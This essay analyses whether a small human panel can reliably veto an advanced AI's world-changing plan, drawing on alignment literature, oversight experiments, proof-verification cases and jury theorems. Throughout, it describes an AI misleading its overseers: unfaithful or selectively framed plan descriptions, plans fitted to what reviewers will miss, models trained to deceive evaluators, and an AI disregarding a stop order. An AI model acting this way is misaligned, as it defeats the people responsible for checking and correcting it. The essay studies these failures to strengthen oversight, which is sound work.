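# Can a small human panel reliably veto an advanced AI's plan for the world?

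## What a final-approval panel is and what its veto assumes

A final-approval panel is a small group of people who see a plan written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, called the proposer, and must approve it before the system carries it out. Its members hold a veto, meaning they can refuse the plan but cannot rewrite it. If the panel refuses, the status quo (whatever would happen without the plan) continues.

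Several proposals for using very capable AI safely end with a human panel that can veto the AI's plan. The idea is attractive partly because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about in a form that a machine could safely pursue, while rejecting a future that looks appalling seems to require no theory of value. The veto is hardest to use well when the plan concerns the whole world and the AI understands the consequences better than the panel does. How reliable the panel would be depends partly on questions that scholars have long studied in juries, committees and legislatures, and partly on newer ones, such as how persuasive an AI can be.

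### The Last Judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, described an early version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and should act where those wishes agree. He then asked what would happen if such an AI worked as designed but still harmed people. The programmers might look at the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the AI. Or they might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0.

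Yudkowsky thought that neither previewing the AI's outcome nor going ahead without a preview was a trivial decision. He worried that a preview lets people from an earlier time veto a later one. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have recoiled from it. Even most abolitionists, he supposed, would have felt disgust at interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A Last Judge would be in the same position, since he thought any good future would contain something that horrifies people now. A preview also creates a temptation to meddle. Yudkowsky imagined religious terrorists building the AI and discovering from the preview that everyone would end up an atheist. He would want them to surround their judge with safeguards to keep them from interfering.

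Yudkowsky's general safety rule against going ahead blind was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. Parts that work well separately may fail together, so the programmers should wait until they have verified that the AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He did not settle how much verification is enough or whether it has to include a Last Judge, but he thought, without being sure, that a finished theory of safe AI would dictate both.

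The single bit matters because it limits how much the judge can shape the result. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could dissolve the AI, leave the decision to a Last Judge, or put the AI's fate to a vote of the programming team, which is the nearest thing in the essay to a panel. But someone who keeps refusing designs until a pleasing one turns up is steering the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow at least three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since a choice among three options carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Choosing among sixteen designs would carry four bits, and he thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to do it.

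He also wrote that, until the last decision, anyone can say "No" and leave humanity no worse off than before. This is true if humanity's situation would otherwise stay the same. But in the same essay he expects some careless AI project to destroy humanity sooner or later, and if he is right, a refusal leaves humanity exposed to that danger.

### Previews and informed approval

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the idea further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished a "genie", an AI that carries out one command and waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which pursues long-range goals on its own. Either could preview its actions by predicting their main results and asking for confirmation. Bostrom used "ratification" to mean human review of an AI's plans before they take effect. In his example, the developers first build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and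 ask it what a planned sovereign would do. The oracle might show pictures of the future, give statistics on how many sentient beings will exist and how well they will fare, and tell the life stories of a few randomly chosen individuals. It might also point out features that nobody had thought to ask about. If the predicted future looks ruined, the developers scrap the sovereign's code.

Bostrom's reservations about a preview differed from Yudkowsky's. Rival factions might accept an impartial verdict while each expected to be proved right, then start fighting once they saw the verdict. Sponsors might lose their nerve when they saw what sacrifices the morally best outcome required. Reviewers who could send back every draft might shape the future to suit present tastes. On balance, he still thought it prudent to use a preview if one was available, and he suggested giving the reviewer a simple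 veto that could be used only a few times before the whole project ended. Its main purpose was to make a catastrophic error less likely, not to get every detail right.

In Bostrom's example, the oracle that makes the forecast is separate from the system under review, which may not be true for a final-approval panel. Even an honest forecaster may not be enough. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that a conversation can cover only a small part of the future, so the AI has to summarise and direct people's attention to the details that would spoil the outcome for them. An AI cannot pick out those details if it is wrong about human values and does not know how it is wrong. On this account, a preview helps when the AI knows that some feature might bother people but is unsure whether they would really hate it.

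John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a more everyday arrangement in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He expected AI to outperform people at practically every job, creating strong economic pressure to let it run companies and perhaps governments and armies. He proposed building capable systems that limit their own autonomy by asking a human for approval before any consequential action, which might include a large enough transaction or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI might therefore need to teach a good deal of background and then quiz the human to check that they understood it.

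This kind of quiz would catch a reviewer who approves the plan without understanding it. It is less likely to catch one who understands only what the AI chose to teach, because the same AI writes the plan, teaches it and writes the quiz. Someone else would therefore have to write at least part of the quiz.

Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. People would press to drop the rule because it slows things down, and regulators, once involved, might use it to stop AI from doing work it should do. He compared this with the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A panel that meets once, to review one very large plan, avoids much of the delay but has to understand far more at once.

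### How a veto differs from other kinds of control

People can control an AI at many points. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a study of AI systems that act as well as answer, lists setting the goal, approving the plan, confirming a transaction, watching the system work, intervening, inspecting the result and investigating afterwards. Each position gives the person different information and a different workload.

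A panel member has a narrower choice than someone who sets the goal, because she can only approve one plan or keep the status quo. If both are poor, she can't propose a third option. She can reject the plan and hope that the AI writes a better one.

Monitoring a plan while it runs has a large advantage over approving it beforehand, because people can see what is actually happening instead of relying on a forecast. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions such a system might take, so somebody has to supervise during execution. The argument concerns present-day agents, but it counts at least as strongly against approving an enormous plan once and then not monitoring it. As a middle course, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that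 follows orders of limited scope and can query its user before and during a task, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. A panel could get some of the same benefit by approving a plan in stages, if the plan divides into stages that people can still reverse.

People use an off switch after the AI has begun to act. Bostrom observed that a "stop" command works only for benign failures. If carrying out the original order has become the AI's final goal, it will disregard a later order to stop. A panel uses its veto before the AI has taken any step, and most of the veto's value lies in that timing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for permission after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

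Most current guidance mixes these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A final-approval panel relies almost entirely on one such point, the riskiest and least reversible. Past reliability is little help there, because no AI has a track record with plans for the world.

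### Two errors and their costs

To count a panel's errors, we need a standard for which plans it should refuse. One standard that doesn't require first settling what is good for the world is what the members themselves would decide if they fully understood a plan's consequences. A bad plan is one they would then refuse, and a good plan is one they would accept. A miss is the approval of a bad plan, and a false veto is the refusal of a good one. If Yudkowsky's American of 1800 would have accepted the year 2000 after learning everything about it, then refusing it would have been a false veto. These definitions don't cover the danger that the members might understand a plan perfectly and accept it even though it is terrible for everybody else.

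For example, suppose a panel has seven members, each of whom approves a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad plan with probability 0.2, and that one plan in ten is bad. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. The two approval probabilities are rather generous estimates of the members' accuracy.

Suppose one member decides alone on 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad and 900 are good. She approves 20 of the bad plans (20%) and refuses 90 of the good ones (10%). She therefore approves 830 plans, of which 20, or about 2.4%, are bad. If the AI had carried out every plan it proposed, 10% of the plans carried out would have been bad.

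The same result follows from the odds. Before the review, the odds that a plan is bad are 1 to 9. Her approval multiplies them by her approval rate for bad plans divided by her rate for good ones, 0.2/0.9, which gives 2 to 81, or a 2.4% chance that the plan is bad. This figure depends on the AI as much as on her. If half of the AI's plans were bad, 18% of the plans the same member approved would be bad. If only one in a hundred were bad, about 0.2% would be.

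Of the 170 plans she refuses, 90 are good, so slightly more than half of her refusals are mistakes. People around her may notice. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay about a variant in which an idealised, computed version of a person holds the veto, describes a sensible team that switches off its judge after repeated refusals. The team reasonably but wrongly thinks the judge is malfunctioning, and it fears that a rival will launch something worse. In our example, a team would have some grounds for that suspicion, because with no other evidence, a plan she refuses is more likely to be good than bad.

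Whether those false vetoes are worth accepting depends on how many of them would together do as much harm as one miss. The table compares the lone member's losses over 1,000 plans with those of two cruder policies, counting one lost good plan as one unit.

| Policy | Bad plans carried out | Good plans lost | Loss at cost ratio 1 | Loss at cost ratio 10 | Loss at cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
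| Carry out every plan | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One member decides | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 | 2,090 |
| Refuse every plan | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Compared with no check at all, the member stops 80 bad plans but also vetoes 90 good ones, so she is worth having if approving a bad plan is more than 90/80, or about 1.1, times as harmful as vetoing a good one. Compared with refusing every plan, she lets through 810 good plans and 20 bad ones, which is better only if the ratio of those harms is below 810/20, or 40.5. Above that, refusing all such plans would be better than relying on her.

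The ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false veto is hard to estimate for a plan for the world. Approving a bad plan might do permanent harm, while vetoing a good one might only cause a delay until the AI offers another good plan. In that case, the ratio could be far above 40. If the status quo is itself dangerous, as it was in Yudkowsky's picture, false vetoes do more harm and the ratio drops. Anyone who defends a panel for decisions of this size should therefore explain what happens after a refusal.

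The rules on resubmission matter too. Suppose the AI may try up to three times. If each attempt is a fresh plan with the usual one-in-ten chance of being bad, the chance that a bad plan eventually gets past the lone member rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%. If the AI submits the same bad plan three times and she judges it anew each time, the chance that she passes it at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A limit on the number of tries therefore protects less than it seems to unless somebody also checks that each new plan is really new.

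A veto can also change the plans that reach the panel. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* warns that a false sense of security might lead a team to launch an AI only because it trusts the judge to catch mistakes, just as a driver might take more risks after coming to believe that a seatbelt protects against everything. In the example, the veto's benefit would disappear if the developers became so careless that one plan in three was bad. Then 10% of the plans that the member approved would be bad, the same share as if the developers had kept their earlier level of care and had no review.

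### Eight premises

A single member with these error rates already does some good. The case for relying on a whole panel has a stronger conclusion and depends on eight premises.

1. The description that the members see is faithful to the plan and to what the plan would bring about.
2. Given such a description, the members can tell good plans from bad.
3. Their errors differ, so that one member notices what another overlooks.
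4. The voting rule and the discussion turn a member's doubt into a refusal.
5. The AI's arguments do not mislead the members.
6. The AI has not fitted the plan to what the members will pass.
7. The members use the veto when they should.
8. When the panel refuses, the AI does not carry out the plan.

If all eight assumptions hold, bad plans rarely get through. In practice most will hold to some degree, and some matter more than others. If the third fails completely, so that the seven members always make the same mistakes, the panel is only as good as one member, and in the example 2.4% of approved plans are still bad. A failure of the first can do more damage. Suppose the AI describes half of its bad plans so favourably that they look like good ones. A lone member then approves those at her rate for good plans, 0.9, which raises her overall chance of approving a bad plan from 0.2 to 0.55 and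 the share of bad plans among those she approves from 2.4% to 6.4%. If the AI describes every bad plan that way, the share returns to 10% and her approval carries no information. Adding colleagues who read the same description would not help.

The first, fifth and sixth premises all concern the AI's influence on the members, and they can fail separately. For example, a plan to end a famine might also leave one company in permanent control of the world's grain stores. If the description omits the company, it is unfaithful. If it mentions the company but the AI persuades the members that the control is temporary, the AI's argument has misled them. In a third case, every sentence is true and nobody argues for the plan, but the AI picked it out of thousands because it predicted that these particular members would not think to worry about grain stores. A fact-checker would help in the first case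 and perhaps in the second, but would find no false statement in the third.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list for a single overseer. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access corresponds roughly to the first two premises, fitting intentions to the seventh, and causal power to the eighth. The third and fourth premises match none of the four conditions because they arise only in a group. The sixth also matches none, because it concerns how the proposer chose the plan and could fail even with a well-informed and conscientious overseer.

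*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, gives a more practical list of what reviewers need: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and some way to change what happens. Where these are missing, it argues, approval is mostly a formality. Time is not listed separately among the eight premises, but the second plainly depends on it, because a member who could recognise a bad plan after a year of study may be unable to do so in an afternoon.

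The eighth premise, that the plan stops when the panel says no, differs from the others because it is a matter of technical control. In Schulman's proposal the AI enforces the limit on itself, and the choice of members, the voting rule and the length of the discussion don't affect whether engineers can build a system that reliably does so. The following sections therefore assume that the eighth premise holds.

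## Whether a person can recognise a bad plan

The lone member in the example approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. She can be that accurate only if the AI has described its plan faithfully and she can tell from the description what the plan would cause. Whether any real person could judge a plan for the world that accurately depends partly on how much easier it is to check a plan than to invent one.

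### Checking and inventing

Some solutions are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can take months of computing, but anyone with a laptop can multiply two candidates and see at once whether they are right. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. If so, the judge only has to be able to follow the AI's result, even if she couldn't have produced it herself.

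The history of mathematics gives him some support. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) retells several cases. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Nick Katz asked questions during the refereeing that exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. Katz had not proved the theorem himself, but he could see where this proof failed. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ran to some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, its referees were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computations. Vladimir Voevodsky found serious errors in his own work years after publication. They had survived because nobody checks every hard technical step in the work of a trusted author.

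Katz needed to find one flaw, whereas Hales's referees had to make sure there were none. A flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. But to approve a plan, a judge has to rule out flaws that nobody has pointed out, which is why some researchers want a second AI to argue against the first. Multiplying two primes is a poor guide to judging a plan, because one short calculation is enough to rule out any error in the answer.

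A judge can also reject a proposal without finding its flaw. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal what he believed was a proof of a well-known conjecture about magic squares. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and advised him to rewrite the argument so that a computer could check it. Fukui did so and found the gap. A panel could treat plans for the world with the same suspicion, and it would often be right if most such plans were bad. But it would be judging each plan by how other plans had turned out, so it would reject the good ones too.

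Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI's output takes effect in the real world, which people understand only in part. If the plan achieves something people could not already achieve, the AI knows something they don't, at the very least that this series of actions leads to that result. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do, unless the AI is weaker than they are in that field. He added that people couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect even if the plan came from a human as intelligent as they are who was trying to fool them. He concluded that no AI output is at once checkable by people, powerful enough to save the world, and safe to use only after the check.

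Christiano replied, in the essay already mentioned, that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He had in mind outputs such as contributions to safety research, and he disliked the idea that safety must come from one decisive act. Researchers can test such a contribution and keep only part of it. A plan for the world is much closer to a single decisive act, so even if Christiano is right about research, the panel could still fail to recognise a bad plan.

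Yudkowsky's argument rules out certainty, but the judge doesn't need certainty. The member in the example never traces all of a plan's effects, and she misses a fifth of the bad plans. Even so, she cuts the share of bad plans from 10% of those she reviews to 2.4% of those she approves. Her error rate might stay the same with an honest AI that sometimes makes mistakes, since those mistakes aren't designed to escape her. But an AI that wants a bad plan approved has a strong reason to choose one whose faults she can't see.

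### What the AI knows and what it reports

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined the first premise, that the description is faithful, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The AI can predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. The owners watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end. But some series of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond, even though the AI's internal model of events included the theft.

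The obvious remedy is for the owners to train another component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would reward it for correct answers in cases where they knew the truth. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates what the AI knows into plain language, and the other reports what a person who had seen the video would believe. Their answers differ only where people are wrong, and in those cases the owners don't know which answer to reward.

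"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow ones, and for each it describes a situation in which the method would fail. The aim was a method that works even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training would usually produce the dishonest reporter, but they do show that good answers to questions with known answers are weak evidence about the AI's other answers. A panel that asked whether anyone would end up in control of the world's grain might hear what a well-read outsider would conclude from the documents, instead of what the AI itself knew. Further questions wouldn't help if the AI answered them all in the same way.

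Another approach is to look inside the AI instead of asking it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity to see whether the right answer was still there. It usually was. The best classifier recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging because it means a model can give a false answer while a readable trace of the true one remains. However, the researchers could measure how often their classifier was wrong because they knew the correct answers, and nobody could know the correct answer to a question about the state of the world thirty years after a plan begins.

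### How well people judge AI's work

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on the second premise, that people can judge what they are shown. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a computer program. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try.

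If the judge in the example suffered the larger increase, she would approve bad plans with probability 0.44 instead of 0.2, and 5.2% of the plans she approved would be bad. That estimate deserves little weight, because in 2025 other researchers who examined the study's code reported bugs that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. The study's models were also much weaker than today's. The original reason for expecting the effect still holds, though. If a trainer rewards approval and the people who approve miss some errors, the training rewards those errors as much as correct work.

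Assistance can reduce an evaluator's errors or add to them, depending on its form. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues had people check factual claims in AI output with help from another AI. The help made people more accurate overall, but they relied on the assisting AI too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A panel's staff could apply this by giving members the evidence before anyone's conclusion, although evidence about a plan for the world would consist largely of forecasts.

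By 2026, the harder problem in some fields was that the judges knew less than the AI. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading theorist. At first they marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correct on nearly 90%. They then gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the experts had made the mistakes and pointed them out, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

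In the first round of marking, several correct results were rejected because the experts' own answers were wrong. On a panel, these rejections would be false vetoes. The second round fits Christiano's view fairly well, since the physicists could confirm the errors once they saw them. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, now runs an old paper of his through the model every day and nearly always gets comments back. All this gives a sensible judge a reason to back down when the AI tells her that she is wrong. Backing down would make her more accurate if the AI were honest, but would weaken the veto when she needs it if the AI were dishonest. She can't learn from the physics test which kind of AI she is dealing with.

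In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability widens. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the stronger player's score is higher by *d*, the weaker player wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a player who is 400 points behind has a 1 in 11 chance. A player's score at a particular oversight game rises with general ability, except at the bottom, where the player can't do the task at all, and at the top, where further ability no longer helps.

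Researchers fitted a model of oversight to four games played by AI systems, then calculated how well oversight could work through a chain in which each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding a backdoor hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

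No people took part as overseers, and nobody knows where a panel reviewing a plan for the world would fall on such a scale. The results varied enough between games to show that the form of the task can matter as much as the gap. Finding a hidden backdoor is probably the closest of the games to checking a plan for a concealed fault. If the judge in the example caught only 10% of bad plans and still approved 90% of good ones, she would approve 90% of both, and her approval would give no information about whether a plan was good.

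Perhaps a panel member could rely on the AI's record instead of understanding its plans. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people may obey an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, provided that doing so helps them act on reasons they already have. They then only need to assess how well it has served them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz limited this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. Rost also argues that checks which normally work independently begin to fail together when one side is far more capable, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. An auditor, a monitor and a panel together provide less protection than they appear to if none of them can tell a good result from one that only looks good.

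### The committee that checked the Yang–Mills proof

The most favourable recent case comes from mathematical physics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 1,147 pages. Five experts agreed to check the result and accepted it in November, but not by reading through the whole proof for mistakes.

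The AI had also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every logical step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who made up the committee, explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for people was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Early in November the committee was checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

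The committee found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. Without the committee, the kernel would have kept correctly certifying a theorem that proved slightly less than OpenAI had announced. OpenAI supplied both the proof and the weak test, much as the AI in Schulman's proposal would supply both the plan and the quiz about it.

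Such mismatches are common enough to matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepts it as well-formed. But the theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice quickly. The post also discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed might have assumed so. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar dispute over an OpenAI proof about fluid flow, where critics questioned whether the formal statement captured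 the informal one.

The arrangement works very well when the statement is short and already agreed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on 20 November 2026 as seventeen million lines of Lean, and Fukui reports that mathematicians certified it within about a day. They could do this because people had written the statement into Lean's shared library years earlier. In other cases, the statement itself is hard to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions in one recent formal version. The blog's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

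A plan for the world has no such kernel, because it contains nothing exact for a kernel to check. Nobody has a formal definition of a good outcome, and even with one, a proof would show only that the outcome follows from certain assumptions about how markets, governments and ecosystems respond. If one of those assumptions were false, the proof would still pass. Machines could usefully verify parts of a plan, for example that a control program can never exceed a stated limit, but people would still have to judge everything that connects those parts to the real world.

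The committee also had something firm to compare the theorem with, because physicists and mathematicians had spent decades settling what Yang–Mills theory is. And a mistake would have done little harm. Three papers in OpenAI's collection, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, but retraction can't undo a plan that has already changed the world irreversibly. One part of the procedure does carry over. The five experts wrote their own tests and kept the material until they had run them. A final-approval panel that could demand the same would be harder to satisfy with a test chosen by the proposer.

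### Good futures that horrify their judges

Judges given a perfectly accurate description of a good plan might still reject it because of their values. If Yudkowsky is right that any good future would contain something to horrify people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800, then 0.9 is too high an estimate of the probability that a judge would approve a good plan of that size.

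How much this matters depends on which plans horrify the judge. If the horror is unrelated to quality and halves her approval rate for good and bad plans alike, then over 1,000 plans she refuses 495 good ones instead of 90, but the share of bad plans among those she approves stays at 2.4%. If good plans are the strange ones, so that she approves only 30% of them but still approves 20% of bad plans, her approval also becomes much weaker evidence that a plan is good. The last column of the table gives the range of costs within which relying on her is better than either carrying out every plan or refusing every plan.

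| Judge | Good plans refused, of 900 | Bad plans approved, of 100 | Share of approved plans that are bad | Harm of a miss, in false vetoes, for which she is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90 | 20 | 2.4% | 1.1 to 40.5 |
| Horror halves both approval rates | 495 | 10 | 2.4% | 5.5 to 40.5 |
| Horror falls on good plans only | 630 | 20 | 6.9% | 7.9 to 13.5 |

In the last case, the judge is useful only within a narrow range. If she approved just 10% of good plans, 18% of the plans she approved would be bad, compared with 10% of all those the AI proposed, so her approval would be evidence against a plan.

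Telling her to ignore her horror would be a mistake, though. A visitor from 1800 might have recoiled from both interracial marriage and hydrogen bombs, and few people today would call the second reaction a prejudice. She needs some way to tell which of her reactions she would still have if she understood more.

Yudkowsky offered a rough scale, which he called distance, for the gap between what a person decides and what she would want if she knew more. For example, she may ask for box A because she wrongly believes that it holds a diamond. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained, so an explanation can prevent a false veto. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious. For a panel this might take years, with the AI as the likely teacher. At a long distance, her present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible even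 with an explanation, so she would have to approve something she could not understand or refuse something that a wiser version of herself would want.

In such cases, Yudkowsky wanted his AI to heed a "no" from people's distant future selves more readily than a "yes". If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can follow now, their preference is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He thought preventing something narrow should take less agreement than bringing something narrow about. This supports a veto, but mainly over particular features. A panel that rejects a whole plan for the world because of one feature also rejects everything else in it, including any measures against existing dangers.

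### An idealised judge

If people today know too little to judge the plan, an AI could compute a better-informed version of a particular person to serve as the Last Judge. In principle, this version could understand a plan that no living person could follow, and disregard reactions that the original person would later regret.

Thomas Cederborg criticises this idea in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He warns that the veto might fail because of a technical fault, or that reckless people who believe they have found the right goal for an AI might remove it. His deeper objection is that there are a great many ways to turn a person into an idealised mind and none of them is objectively correct, so even a very intelligent AI can't discover the right one.

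He illustrates this with a man called Steve. The designers hold a mistaken theory of what a human mind is, so their procedure starts from something close to Steve but not quite him. The resulting mind is very intelligent and understands exactly what has happened. Because it knows it did not come from a human being, it feels uneasy about interfering with anything humans have begun, and so it approves a terrible plan. Giving the real Steve a veto would not help, since he doesn't see the flaw either. If he did, he would not have joined the project. The AI also would not warn anyone, because its goal comes from its designers' definitions, including their mistakes, and from its point of view nothing has gone wrong.

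Cederborg argues that requiring the idealised mind to endorse the procedure that produced it favours minds that approve of any procedure that leads to them. The requirement also tends to exclude a mind that has noticed a flaw in the procedure, and the designers would most want that mind as a judge if they built the AI's goal on the same flawed assumption. He argues that idealising the person further doesn't solve the problem, because errors in the starting assumptions can grow as the idealisation continues, and the original person may be unable to comprehend the resulting mind. Even a successful procedure might protect only Steve, because billions of other people have no special connection to the judge.

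Cederborg does not give a probability for any of these failures, and the case of Steve requires a rather peculiar mistake. He accepts that an idealised judge might do some good and objects only to relying on one. His examples are enough to support that modest conclusion. An idealised judge could reasonably add a second chance to stop a plan, if living people kept their own veto and did not become less careful because of it. The extra protection would depend on whether the idealised judge and the living people miss different plans.

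The objection also applies to the definition of a bad plan as one that the members would refuse if they fully understood it. A member might reach different verdicts depending on how she was fully informed, and then nobody could say whether her refusal was a false veto without first choosing one way of informing her. The problem mostly disappears when she needs to learn only a little to judge the plan. If she learns that a plan to end a famine would give one company permanent control of the world's grain, she can refuse it that afternoon, and she would still refuse it under almost any way of informing her further.

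## Panel size and shared mistakes

The lone member in the example approves a fifth of bad plans. Six colleagues could catch most of those, but only if they tend to notice different faults. How much a larger panel helps therefore depends largely on how often its members make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable a majority vote is when each voter is only fairly reliable. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and it has two conditions:

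- **Competence:** every voter picks the correct option with the same probability, which is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is right.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group and approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The wrong side may well come up more often in a few tosses, but over a thousand, the share of correct tosses will be close to the coin's bias, so a bias above one half makes a correct majority likely.

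On a panel of three under majority rule, two approvals pass a plan. If each member has a 20% chance of approving a bad plan, and their mistakes are independent, all three approve it with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Exactly two approve it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 0.096, because there are three possible pairs. The panel therefore misses 10.4% of bad plans, about half as many as one member alone.

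With seven members, a bad plan needs at least four mistaken approvals:

Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ for *k* = 4 to 7 ≈ 0.033

Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of seven. The panel misses about 3.3% of bad plans, compared with 20% for one member. It makes fewer mistakes about good plans too, refusing 0.3% of them instead of 10%. A panel of twenty-five would miss only about 0.04% of bad plans. (A panel could also let any single member refuse a plan, which would change all these figures.)

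The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Under the definition of a bad plan, there is one only if the members would agree once fully informed. If they would still disagree because they value different things, a four-to-three vote might involve no mistake, and the calculation wouldn't apply.

### When most members are wrong

A plan may be so far beyond the members' understanding that each of them is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and each added pair of members makes the panel more likely to be wrong. If each member approves a bad plan with probability 0.6, a majority of seven approves it with probability 0.71 and a majority of twenty-five with probability 0.85.

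Engels and colleagues calculated a 10% success rate for finding a hidden backdoor, which suggests that panel members could be wrong more often than right. If seven independent members each had that success rate and decided by majority vote, they would pass 99.7% of bad plans, compared with 90% for one member. Before enlarging a panel, people therefore need some reason to think that its members are right more often than wrong about the plans that matter most.

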